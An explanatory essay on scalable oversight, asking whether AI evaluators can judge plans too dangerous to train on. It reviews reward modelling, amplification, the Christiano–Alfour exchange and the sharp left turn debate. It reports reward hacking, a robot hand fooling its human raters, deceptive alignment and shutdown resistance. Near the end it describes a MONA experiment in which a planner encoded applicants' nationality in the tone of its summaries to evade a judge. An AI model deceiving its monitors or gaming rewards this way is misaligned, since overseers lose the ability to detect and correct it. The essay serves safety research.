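# Can AI evaluators judge plans too dangerous to train on?

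## How AI systems are used to judge other AI systems

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Most of its methods use one AI system to help people judge another. The planner is the system being judged. It proposes plans or actions and learns from the scores they receive. The evaluator helps people decide those scores, and can range from a small network that outputs a single number to a large language model that writes pages of criticism.

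Evaluators learn from cases where somebody can check the answer. Some plans have no such cases, because nobody could responsibly carry them out just to find out whether they go wrong. These are often the plans where a wrong judgement would do the most harm.

### Training by human feedback

For some tasks, such as a backflip, it is hard to write a formula for good performance but easy to tell which of two attempts is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method for such tasks. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better clip in each pair. A separate neural network, now usually called a reward model, learned to predict their picks. The main model then trained by reinforcement learning, trying actions and shifting towards those that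 the reward model scored highly.

The reward model assigns each clip A a number r(A), and a simple rule connects the numbers to human choices:

P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If two clips have equal numbers, the predicted probability that a person picks either one is one half, and a lead of one point raises the probability for the higher clip to about 73%. Training adjusts the numbers until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded picks as closely as possible. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

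Using a reward model saves human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons of clips. Making the comparisons took a person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience. The reward model scored the experience, most of which the person never saw. An AI evaluator therefore did nearly all of the judging, and the result depended on its scores being right for clips that nobody had labelled.

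Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Forty contractors wrote sample answers and ranked answers from OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then used its scores to train GPT-3. The contractors preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

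All of this relies on people's choices reflecting quality, and in the 2017 work they sometimes didn't. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping, and the human judges approved. OpenAI could fix the problem, by drawing lines in the scene that made depth easier to see, because the researchers could work out what had gone wrong. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists cases where people might not be able to do so, such as machine code, a corporate network, a folded protein, or a new gene released into an ecosystem. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, first author Jan Leike used a graph to show the general worry that, as AI progresses, systems can attempt harder tasks while the difficulty of the tasks that people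 can reliably evaluate stays the same.

### Giving the judge assistants

Suppose a city wants a ten-year water supply plan that covers which reservoirs to enlarge, how much groundwater to pump, and what to charge for water. A planner writes a four-hundred-page plan. A city official has to score it but knows too little about construction costs, hydrology and water law to do it well.

Recursive reward modelling, the proposal of Leike and colleagues, builds up the official's help in rounds.

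1. Assistants learn narrow jobs that specialists can score on their own. One checks budgets, and accountants compare its reports; another checks river-flow estimates, and hydrologists compare those; a third looks for missing permits.
2. The official reads the plan alongside the three reports and scores it. A new reward model learns to predict these assisted scores, and the planner trains on them.
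3. Systems from this round help people judge something larger, such as a plan for the whole river basin, and the cycle repeats.

In each round, the assistants' job has to be simpler and narrower than the job they help to judge. The proposal therefore assumes that judging work is generally easier than producing it. With each round, people do a smaller share of the evaluation and leave more of the detail to systems they have come to trust.

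The split into separate checks must also be complete. If no assistant checks whether heavy pumping will make the ground sink, the planner can choose whatever pumping rate improves its other scores. Leike and colleagues suggest having one system propose the split and another search it for omissions. They leave open whether small mistakes in one round grow into larger ones in the next. In his talk, Leike emphasized a more immediate problem. From the second level upward, the person cannot directly check the assistant's work, and Leike did not know how to tell when to trust it.

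*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a training method called iterated amplification. For example, a city official who wants to know whether the city will have enough water if year ten is dry breaks the question into parts: how much water people will use by then, how much the reservoirs would hold after a drought like the worst on record, and whether the city may legally draw on the river in such a year. Copies of an AI model answer the parts, and the official combines the answers. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly. This makes it a better assistant, so the official and the new copies can together answer a somewhat harder question, and the model is trained on that answer too. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering a question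 with access to model M. In this notation, the method repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

At the start the model answers at random and the official does all the work, but later the official mostly coordinates. The standard for a good answer, including any value judgements, comes from how the official divides questions and weighs the parts. No external measure is used at any stage.

The 2018 paper's worked example, which is close to the water plan, compares two designs for a public transit system. A model that imitates human judgements of the designs would inherit human mistakes, and a model that learns from how transit systems turn out would get each data point ten years late. The paper therefore divides the comparison into usefulness, cost and risk, and divides those again, down to questions such as how often the system will be out of service.

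Christiano and colleagues tested the method only on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. A hand-written algorithm divided the questions in place of a person. The model learned the tasks almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 example decisions from the algorithm per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. These results show that the training loop can be stable without correct answers. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, they are not evidence that a person can divide a real water plan into parts that a model can answer.

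Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as a form of iterated amplification that learns a reward instead of answers. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, is a related method.

### Scores before and after the results

The official could score the water plan before or after it is carried out. An outcome-based reward comes afterwards and depends on results, such as whether the taps ran and how much the plan cost. A process-based reward comes beforehand and depends on whether the plan looks sound to a well-informed judge. Ought, the research organisation that built the AI research assistant Elicit, illustrated this contrast in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* with a business adviser. The adviser could learn from actions that turned out to bring good returns, or from actions that a supervisor with AI tools for examining them judges to be good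 in advance.

The word "process" has a different meaning in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), where process-based feedback means marking each step of a model's reasoning, regardless of when the feedback is given. The paper's rule of thumb still applies here: outcome-based feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process-based feedback suits most others.

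Recursive reward modelling does not fit neatly into either outcome-based or process-based evaluation. The proposal refers throughout to people evaluating outcomes, but the outcomes in its main examples are a finished novel and a finished research paper, which a judge can read the same day. The outcome of a water plan is the water supply over the next ten years. On the day of scoring, the official has only a document and some forecasts, so the score is process-based even though the proposal describes the method as evaluating outcomes.

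Evaluators may have no choice but to judge long-range work by foresight. According to Ought, gathering outcome data for tasks like multi-decade forecasting or policy ranges from expensive to impossible. Ought also prefers foresight for safety, because a system trained on measured results has an incentive to tamper with the measurements. *MONA* (2025) supports this with an experiment. Its method trains an agent to look only one step ahead and relies on an overseer's approval for foresight. The researchers tried replacing the overseer's opinion with a trial run, in which a frozen agent played out the rest of the episode and its final score served as the approval. Agents quickly learned to exploit this, and multi-step reward hacking returned, with agents again getting high scores through loopholes in the scoring. The paper's lesson is that approval must depend on whether the plan seems good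 to the overseer, not on what happens next.

However, once results no longer count toward the score, nothing in training corrects an overseer who is wrong about them. There is also an incentive to train on final results because, as Ought concedes, a system that does so can almost always do better on any single metric.

### Generalisation and distribution shift

Generalisation is how well a system performs on cases unlike those it trained on. In an encouraging early example, the language models that Ouyang and colleagues trained could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in the fine-tuning data. Distribution shift is the difference between the cases a system trained on and those it meets in use. The shift is large for an evaluator that learned from plans for village wells and two-year pipe repairs and then has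 to score a ten-year plan for a city of five million.

Unfamiliar cases are a bigger problem for evaluators than for most models. Leike and colleagues point out that machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only for inputs like their training data, but a reward model must be accurate about situations the planner has never been in, or it cannot steer the planner away from bad ones. In 2018, they knew of no principled solution. Their stopgaps were to detect unfamiliar cases and hand them to a person, or to widen the training data until it covers every relevant case. Handing over a case returns it to the person who needed the evaluator's help. Widening the data fails for a plan that nobody dares to carry out, at least if the label has to come from the result.

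### What makes a plan untrainable

An untrainable plan is one that would do too much harm if it went wrong for anyone to carry it out just to label the result. Discussions of such plans often conflate three properties that can occur separately.

A plan can be complex without being dangerous to try. For example, a new schedule for every pump and valve in the city might have thousands of settings that no engineer could understand. The water company can run it for one night, read the pressure gauges and go back to the old schedule in the morning. It can then use the results to label the plan, even though people could not judge the plan themselves.

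Delay is a different obstacle to labeling plans by their results. Planting forest above a reservoir to keep silt out is a simple plan, and the city can reverse it by cutting down the trees, but the effect takes a decade to show. Labels for such a plan arrive slowly, though other cities' records may already contain some.

Some failures are permanent. Pumping a coastal aquifer too hard draws in seawater, and the damage can outlast everyone who approved the pumping. The plan fits in one sentence, and the harm may show within a few seasons. Permanence alone does not make a plan too dangerous to train on, since a city with two hundred wells could sacrifice one and learn from it. The experiment is ruled out when the permanent harm would be too large for anyone to accept in exchange for a label, as it would be for a city with a single aquifer. Leike and colleagues treat this as a separate challenge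 because a researcher can restart a simulation after any disaster, but an agent in the real world must learn about unsafe states without visiting them.

By this definition, most ten-year water plans are trainable in principle. They are complex and their effects come late, but a city can usually correct course in year three. The methods above were built mainly to handle complexity, and assistants do this by breaking a large judgement into smaller ones. They help with delay only as far as their forecasts are accurate. When a plan could cause irreversible harm, they make it possible to judge the plan without trying it, but that judgement has to be right the first time.

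### Practice in late 2026

Simpler AI evaluators are already in common use. Some models learn from human feedback through a reward model, which is an AI evaluator that scores their outputs. Variants of this method have been used to train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In Anthropic's variant, constitutional AI, a language model compares answers against a written list of principles, and its choices replace many of those made by people.

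Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) state in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is no documented case of frontier laboratories using scalable oversight protocols, which include the recursive schemes, in production. The claim rests on this one paper, which is mainly about oral examinations to test whether researchers understand the work that AI does for them. Laboratories also publish only part of how they train their models, so the lack of documentation is weak evidence that they don't use these protocols.

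Less formal judging of AI by AI seems to be spreading inside the laboratories. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They also cite a post by Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, which places Anthropic at a stage of adoption where automatic reviews check the work and people step in only for exceptions. An OpenAI researcher who writes as "roon" remarked that there was little choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read what the first had written. These remarks come from posts and concern code review, where mistakes are easier to correct because engineers can run a program, see it fail and restore the old version. Bodkin and colleagues worry about exceptions in which a flaw enters the training of the next model, where it may go undetected and fixing it means training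 the model again.

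## The objection and Christiano's reply

Engineers can usually undo bad code that an AI reviewer has approved. In a written discussion on 11 December 2022, Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, asked Paul Christiano what could replace that correction when a plan is too dangerous to run. Christiano had helped develop several of the methods above and was then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* is the transcript.

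Christiano began with a simple account of how supervision could work. Developers take a random sample of the planner's decisions, and people score them with help from evaluators. If the scoring is good enough, any action that the planner knows people would reject on reflection will predictably get a low score. The scores then rank actions by how good they are, as far as the planner can tell, and training selects a planner that tries to produce good actions. Christiano saw two main ways this could fail. The scores could be wrong, which is the problem evaluators address. The planner could also behave well in training so that it can pursue other goals later, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

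Alfour had in mind plans powerful enough to end the period in which somebody might build a catastrophic AI system. Such plans are too dangerous to train on, so he asked how anyone would know that the evaluator was well calibrated about them. If it were, then about nine in ten of the plans it rated 90% likely to be safe, for example, would be safe.

### From one day to several years

Alfour set out the problem as a thought experiment in five steps.

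1. People and their evaluator can reliably judge plans that reach up to one day ahead.
2. The planner learns to avoid bad plans of that length, or perhaps of up to a week.
3. The planner gains a new capability and can now plan years ahead.
4. It recommends a bad plan that spans years.
5. People and their evaluator approve the plan, and suffer the consequences.

In the water plan example, the evaluator might have learned from thousands of one-day pumping schedules, each of which the water company could run and check by the next morning. Its scores trained the planner to avoid schedules that empty a tank or burst a main. After more training, the planner can plan ten years of pumping, and it proposes a rate that keeps pressure and cost acceptable every day while seawater slowly seeps into the city's only aquifer. No one-day schedule failed that way, so the evaluator's training never rewarded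 it for checking salt levels.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had stated the underlying difficulty earlier that year in item 10 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Developers can't let a lethally dangerous system act, observe whether it kills or deceives its operators, and train it on the result. They have to train a system while it is still too weak to do harm if misaligned, and the good behaviour has to carry over to a level of ability where misalignment would kill them. Yudkowsky was writing about the system's conduct, while Alfour was asking about the accuracy of its judge, but in both cases developers lack the same labels.

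An official can read a terrible water plan without harming the water, so scoring plans before anyone acts on them may get around the missing labels. Yudkowsky doubts that reading stays safe when the system is much more intelligent than people, because he thinks such a system could probably escape their control just by producing outputs that they look at. If he is right, some proposals are too dangerous to read, and the process-based scoring that Christiano usually had in mind is safe only up to some level of AI ability.

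### How much accuracy carries over

Learning theory gives the objection a more exact form. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that learn from one kind of case, the source, and then have to deal with another, the target. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of existing users and then has to work for a new one. For Alfour's case, the source is one-day plans, the target is plans that span years, and the classifier is an evaluator that marks each plan as safe or harmful. Apart from a term for sampling error, the bound is:

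target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + best joint error

The source error is the share of one-day plans that the evaluator misjudges. Every evaluator that the training method could in principle produce has an error on one-day plans and an error on long plans. The best joint error is the smallest sum of these two errors for any one evaluator.

Any two possible evaluators will disagree about some share of one-day plans and some share of long plans. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two shares for any pair of evaluators.

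The proof compares the trained evaluator with a reference, the evaluator with the lowest joint error. On long plans, the trained evaluator can be wrong only where the reference is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on long plans exceeds their rate on one-day plans by at most half the divergence. On one-day plans, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these limits gives the bound.

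Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evaluator misjudges 2% of one-day plans, half the divergence is 0.40, and the best joint error is 0.05. The bound on its error rate for long plans is then 0.02 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.47. An evaluator that was right about 98% of the plans anyone could test might be wrong about 47% of the long ones, nearly as often as a coin toss would be, or about only 3%. A bound this weak doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will judge long plans well, but it isn't evidence that the evaluator will fail.

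People can estimate two of the three terms without carrying out a dangerous plan. Ordinary tests give the source error. To estimate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell unlabelled cases from the two domains apart. The more easily it succeeds, the larger the divergence. The best joint error is harder to estimate because it includes the error on long plans, which can't be measured without labels for those plans. For spam, it is reasonable to assume the joint error is small, since users mostly agree about what spam is. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that a large joint error can prevent good transfer even if the divergence is zero. When the joint error is large, no single evaluator does well on both kinds of plan, so more one-day data will not produce one.

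For a very flexible model, the bound can be useless. Suppose two evaluators agree about every one-day plan and disagree about every long plan. If the training method could produce either of them, half the divergence is 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. The developers could not tell from one-day labels which of the two they had. However, training is more likely to produce some of the evaluators that fit its data than others, and the bound does not account for this. The skill of Ouyang and colleagues' models carried over to computer code without any guarantee of this kind.

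A few labels from the target would help. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training that gives target examples a weight α and source examples a weight 1 − α. The gap between the weighted error and the target error is at most (1 − α) × (½ × divergence + best joint error). In the example, equal weights would cut this upper bound from 0.45 to 0.225. The developers could also lengthen the plans gradually, from a day to a week to a month, and use the results from each stage to train the evaluator for the next. But they could not collect results from the first stage that is too dangerous to try, or from any after it.

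Everything so far applies to the planner as well. Yudkowsky argues in item 11 of his list that it isn't feasible to let a system fail a million times at building nanotechnology, so a system that succeeds must have capabilities that extend far beyond its training cases. If the planner can acquire such capabilities without the missing examples, the objection holds only if there is some reason the evaluator can't.

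### Two heads on one model

Christiano asked what that reason was. He said the "magic" in Alfour's story was in step 3, where the planner gains a new capability and uses it to do harm, because the story doesn't explain how this happens. He wanted to know how the planner learns to plan a year ahead without acting on year-long plans. Whatever the answer, he would try to explain why the same mechanism could work for the evaluator. He accepted that moving from harmless plans to dangerous ones could cause trouble in specific ways, but denied that a change in the kind of plan was by itself a reason to expect an AI system to start trying to disempower humanity.

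Alfour asked how the evaluator would learn techniques that the planner had picked up by acting in the world. He had been picturing two separate systems, while Christiano had a single system in mind. In the simple version Christiano used for the discussion, the planner and the evaluator share a neural network and differ only in their heads, the final parts that turn the network's internal state into an output. One head proposes actions, and the other answers questions about their effects.

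In the water example, the planner's head proposes a pumping schedule. An official asks the evaluator's head how the schedule would affect the salt level at the coastal wells, and it gives a 30% chance of a rise and a 70% chance of no change. (Christiano's own example was a machine's effect on a room's temperature.) The official questions the evaluator further, compares its answer with other possible answers, and scores the answer for accuracy. The official also uses the answers to score the schedule. The accuracy score trains the evaluator's head, the schedule score trains the planner's head, and both scores train the network beneath the two heads.

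The two heads also have access to the same data from the world. Alfour brought up a planner that consults a calculator. In Christiano's scheme, the planner gets a low score if using the calculator seems like a bad idea given the evaluator's answers. If the planner does use it, both heads have access to the result. This shared access distinguishes the scheme from training a reward model first and then using it to score a separate planner, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

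Christiano wanted the evaluator's answers to be at least as correct as the planner's implicit beliefs. He thought this was possible because those beliefs are already in the network that the two share. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network to improve its training scores, could produce an evaluator that reports those beliefs, and it will produce a different evaluator only if that one scores better. A different one might score better, because people do the scoring and may prefer a convincing answer to a true one. Christiano said his own research focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands something that the evaluator does not use, which is the problem of latent knowledge.

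If the evaluator does use it, step 3 changes. Suppose the network has learned enough about groundwater to choose a pumping rate that will still work in year eight. The evaluator's head can use the same knowledge to answer questions about year eight, so as the planner learns to plan further ahead, the evaluator can judge further ahead too.

This standard is lower than the one Alfour asked about. Christiano was worried about a planner that deliberately uses its abilities to disempower people. Such a planner has to understand something of where its plan leads, and an evaluator with the same understanding could warn people. Christiano said he was not worrying about whether his AI was well calibrated about potential world-ending plans. No AI system, aligned or unaligned, will have practical experience of them. He did expect training to correct a systematically over- or underconfident evaluator,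 but that correction depends on answers that people can score.

Even if the reply succeeds completely, it protects only against harm that the planner foresees. Suppose that an unmapped crack in the rock connects the aquifer to the sea. The planner has no belief about the crack, so the evaluator can match the planner's beliefs perfectly and still approve pumping that ruins the city's water. For an untrainable plan, an accident like this can be as destructive as harm the planner intended.

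### Does any mechanism favour the planner?

Christiano said he could list dozens of ways a planner might learn to plan further ahead than it had ever acted, and he named several. Alfour added another. Each way requires a separate assessment of whether the evaluator would keep up with the planner.

One route is deduction. A planner that knows the aquifer's volume and how fast rain refills it can work out the effect of ten years of pumping without ever having pumped for that long. The evaluator can do the same calculation, and if the planner shows its work, checking the steps may be easier than finding them. However, a planner needs only one line of reasoning that leads to its goal, while an evaluator that approves the plan has to be right that none of the side effects is a disaster. Deduction favours neither of them on a narrow plan, but a plan that affects everything in the city gives the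 evaluator far more to deduce.

A planner can also use a predictive model to forecast the results of many candidate plans and keep the one with the best forecast. Better forecasts make longer plans possible, but they help the evaluator at least as much, because its only task is to forecast the effects of plans. The planner gains an advantage only where the forecasts contain errors, since a search through many candidates tends to select plans that the errors make look good.

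Christiano also mentioned methods that work for some number of steps and carry over to more. For example, a rule that predicts tomorrow's reservoir level from today's level, rainfall and demand can run 3,650 times to cover ten years. Both heads can use the rule, but the planner has an advantage if it carries out its plan day by day, because it can read the gauge each morning and correct yesterday's error. An evaluator that has to approve all ten years in advance gets no such corrections, so its errors can build up. The city could remove most of the planner's advantage by approving the plan one year at a time, unless the first step is irreversible.

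Christiano thought heuristics learned from tasks were a natural way to make step 3 specific. Gradient descent strengthens whatever heuristics help with the training tasks. Some of these, such as ways to find a good strategy for an unfamiliar task, could help a planner run a waterworks or seize power. In a shared network, the evaluator's head has access to the same heuristics, but whether it learns to use them depends on its own training. A heuristic for spotting opportunities can raise the planner's scores directly, but it raises the evaluator's scores only if people ask questions that it helps to answer.

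Alfour's own candidate was real-world experience. He imagined training a planner on increasingly complicated real tasks until it could develop new heuristics quickly, without having to store them in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Christiano asked how contact with the world would produce such heuristics. Alfour gave the example of a model that searches the internet for teaching techniques and tries ten, only the last of which works. Christiano replied that this example did not distinguish a planner that uses the technique to disempower humanity from an evaluator that uses it to understand the planner's proposals.

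That is correct if both heads see all ten trials. But the planner chooses which experiments to run, and the data will be most informative about questions that matter for the planner's task. If the planner keeps what it learns in notes outside the network, the evaluator has the same knowledge only if it can find and understand the notes. A separate evaluator is much worse off, since it learns nothing from the trials until somebody retrains it on them.

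None of these mechanisms gives the planner a skill that an evaluator could not have in principle. Alfour's five steps are therefore incomplete as an argument about the two-headed model, because they do not explain why its evaluator could not have the planner's skills. They fairly describe what can happen to a separate evaluator that people train on short plans and do not update. Between these cases, the planner has practical advantages, such as a narrower task, the chance to correct itself along the way, and the choice of experiments. The size of these advantages is an empirical question.

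### When the planner becomes part of something larger

Alfour then raised a different worry, though he granted that the two heads might work well together at first. A planner acts on its surroundings, uses tools and stores information outside itself, and the system that makes the predictions and takes the actions could gradually become bigger than the planner. The planner's beliefs would then matter less and less. The planner might not notice the change, and the larger system could become dangerous as it gained abilities.

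Christiano gave a simple case in which the planner writes a successor that takes over its job. The hope is that the planner will align the successor, just as people tried to align the planner. The planner might try and fail, either because the task is too hard for anyone or because the planner is especially bad at it. Christiano compared this to his position toward future humans who might build AI. He would want them to do well, but he had no magic solution to give them. He saw it as more his job to find out whether a planner's entanglement with outside tools makes alignment harder than it is for a plain successor.

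Christiano's main answer was that the worry looked like "buck-passing". If people are step 0, the AI system they build is step 1, and the system it builds is step 2. The worry is that people can't align step 1 because step 1 will build step 2 and be unable to align it. If step 2 is hard to align because it will build step 3, nobody has yet named a difficulty. If it is hard to align for some other reason, that reason probably applies to step 1 already, and people can discuss it there. Christiano also asked whether the scores given to the planner's decisions would fail to capture their effects on later systems, since people are supposed to score decisions by their expected consequences, which include those effects.

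Alfour thought they would. He expected people to see less and less of the computation and the consequences that matter as the system grows. He compared this to human history, in which he thought writing, markets and computers had moved people further and further from leaving descendants, which is what evolution selected them for. Christiano replied that people had never cared about that goal. He added that AI would speed up both the changes and the work of dealing with them, so Alfour would have to argue that AI systems will change in ways they are trying to avoid, without getting similarly better at preventing it. Alfour agreed that he had been working toward that argument, but they ran short of time and moved on.

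The buck-passing answer is good against an argument that always places the difficulty in the next system. It is weaker against the entanglement Alfour described, a specific difficulty that can arise at step 1. Christiano conceded that human feedback, adversarial training (training on cases designed to make a model fail) and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) do not help much with it. He also agreed that a single AI system with a workspace as basic as pencil and paper can do kinds of thinking that do not occur within the network. In principle, he said, such a system could deliberately disempower everyone without any internal representation that it was doing so.

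That possibility is a problem for his own standard. An evaluator that knows everything the network believes gives no warning if the dangerous part of the plan exists only in a file of notes, or in the combined work of many copies of the planner. People would have to extend the evaluator to cover the notes and the other copies, and judge the whole system instead of the network. Christiano and Alfour agreed that this might be the main crux of their disagreement, but did not resolve it.

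### Do capabilities generalise further than alignment?

Near the end, Christiano asked how close Alfour's view was to the "sharp left turn", an idea from Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that at some point an AI system will become able to master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering. He expects its alignment, the good behaviour its developers trained into it, to fail at the same moment.

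His reason is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, because they share the same logical structure. Training therefore pulls a system strongly towards general competence. It doesn't determine what the system will use that competence for, and Soares sees no comparably strong pull towards the goals that the developers prefer. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, partly by making food and sex pleasant. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, but kept pursuing those pleasures and invented condoms so that they could have sex without conceiving.

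Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry by arguing that training corrects false beliefs because they cause wrong predictions. A goal that fits every training case but goes wrong elsewhere produces no errors in training, so nothing corrects it.

Beren Millidge takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He argues that judging outcomes is probably easier than bringing them about, and therefore generalises further and more robustly. As evidence, he notes that reward models are often much smaller and easier to train than the main model. A small layer on top of the main network is often enough, much like the evaluator's head in Christiano's scheme.

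This evidence supports Christiano on one point. If a small addition can turn a network's internal state into good judgements, the network must already contain most of what the judgements require. But people select and check reward models using cases they can judge themselves. The small size of the addition shows that human approval is easy to predict in those cases, but the predictions could still be wrong for a ten-year plan whose effects no rater can foresee.

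The evolutionary evidence is also limited, because natural selection could not read a plan in advance, ask questions about it, or foresee problems and change its method. Soares acknowledges that people, who can foresee such difficulties, have a better chance than natural selection had. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute with mostly pessimistic conclusions, also finds the analogy with evolution poor. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how much people will supervise them.

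The review also distinguishes two ways of selecting good ideas: testing them against new outside evidence, as evolution does, and discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what is already known. Mathematicians built most of their subject by discernment, without software to verify their proofs, and their discernment improved as they worked. An evaluator judging a plan too dangerous to train on must rely on discernment alone, but so must a planner trying to invent such a plan without testing it.

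In a related argument that the review quotes, Quintin Pope, another participant in the dispute, says that a system can teach itself in a field only if it is better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. A planner that improves by its own reflection must therefore contain a capable judge. This supports Christiano's reply, but the planner's internal judge has to recognise plans that work, which may not be the plans people would want.

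Soares and Millidge are partly talking about different abilities, and an evaluator needs both. It has to foresee what a plan will do, which is a capability, and tell people about anything they would object to, which is a matter of alignment. Soares expects the foresight to keep working. In a story about an imaginary company, he supposes that the developers trained their system not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and to accept being shut down. After the sharp left turn, the training against wishful thinking still works, but the system starts to resist shutdown and to deceive its operators if that is useful.

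*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* identifies a similar problem. It argues that neural network training favours simple solutions, which helps a model keep acting smart in new situations but does less to keep it acting in line with human values. On this view, the main obstacle is not that the model will be confused about what its supervisors want. If so, the evaluator in Alfour's story may well understand the ten-year plan and what people would think of it. It is harder to tell whether its answer reflects that understanding, and neither Soares's analogy nor Millidge's small reward models can settle this.

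### What the reply depends on

Christiano's reply works for an untrainable plan only under four conditions.

The planner and the evaluator need comparable training, not just the same episodes. If the planner learns from what happened while the evaluator learns from what people thought of its answers, one could develop skills that the other isn't rewarded for using, even if both are heads of a single network.

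The evaluator must also report what the planner knows. Gradient descent could produce an evaluator that does this, but it could also produce one that tells people what they expect to hear. The two score equally well wherever people's expectations are correct.

The evaluator's judgements have to stay reliable when a planner is searching for plans that score well. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues concerns the average error over a fixed range of cases, but a planner that trains on the evaluator's scores shifts its proposals towards whatever scores well. An evaluator that wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand might be adequate for plans that arrive at random, but useless against a planner that can find the harmful plans it approves.

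Finally, evaluators need sound human judgement to start from and a way to extend it to plans that people can't check unaided. In the two-headed scheme, a person working with the evaluator decides the scores for both heads, so that person's blind spots affect both. Yudkowsky believes that the extension is impossible for the plans that matter most, because a plan powerful enough to make the world safe would rely on facts that people don't know, and they couldn't check it. Christiano hopes that evaluators can explain enough of a dangerous plan for people to see that it would disempower them. But he warned that training on human ratings might work until AI systems pass human level and only then fail. Even a laboratory test with deliberately weakened overseers could miss this failure, because language models have been trained on so much human writing.

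## When the planner learns from outcomes and the evaluator from judgements

In Christiano's two-headed model, people's judgements train both heads. A developer who wants a stronger planner has an obvious reason to reward it for results instead, but the two heads' training is then no longer comparable.

### Strategies that nobody judged

Suppose a planner runs a simulated waterworks for ten years and earns a point for every month in which pressure and cost stay within limits. Reinforcement learning on those points passes credit backwards. In a situation s, training strengthens the action a that has the highest value of

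r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward. If opening a certain valve in March leads, through forty other settings, to a good October, training makes the planner more likely to open that valve. Nobody has to know why it helps, or even to notice that the planner does it.

*MONA*, the Google DeepMind paper on rewarding foresight, gives the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A human judge scoring each move as it was played would have marked it down.

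Go has an exact rule for who wins, so a move that wins is good even if no one understands it. A water company has no such rule and measures its results through gauges, bills and complaints. A baffling plan that scores well on those might be an improvement no engineer has thought of, or it might exploit something those measures miss, and the people in charge may be unable to tell which.

The evaluator learns much less from its training. A choice between two clips or two answers carries at most one bit of information and reflects only the differences the rater noticed. If no rater sees why the valve matters, no number of comparisons will teach the evaluator that it does. Longer tasks make this worse because they give the planner more time to interfere with the tools people use to check it, more combinations of actions to choose from, and more chances to reach situations that people have never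 seen.

### The same model on both sides

In common training arrangements, the planner and evaluator are more separate than two heads on one network. Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model as a separate network from the planner. A prompted judge is a general language model that follows written instructions, often without any training on the planner's work. With verifiable rewards, a program replaces the judge and checks whether the code passes its tests or the answer matches the key, so the planner improves but no evaluator learns.

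An experiment in *MONA* shows how a planner can get past a judge that started as the same model. Both were Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, but the researchers trained only the planner, using reinforcement learning.

The planner decided on applications for a $5,000 loan in two steps. It first wrote a summary of the relevant facts. The judge read the summary and gave a penalty of up to 1 point if it mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The planner then saw only its own summary and accepted or rejected the application, earning +1 if it agreed with the recorded decision and −1 if it didn't.

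The researchers made nationality a perfect predictor of the recorded decisions. They marked each application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30% of the marks at random. They then made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected one English. Cash flow predicted the recorded decision 70% of the time, so a planner that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 points per decision.

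The planner trained on results scored well above 0.4, while its average penalty from the judge stayed below 0.002. It had learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned slightly more than she spent, the summary emphasized how small the loan was next to her income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary included a warning that she had hardly any money left over. Swapping nationalities across the test applications also sharply reduced the planner's score, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality.

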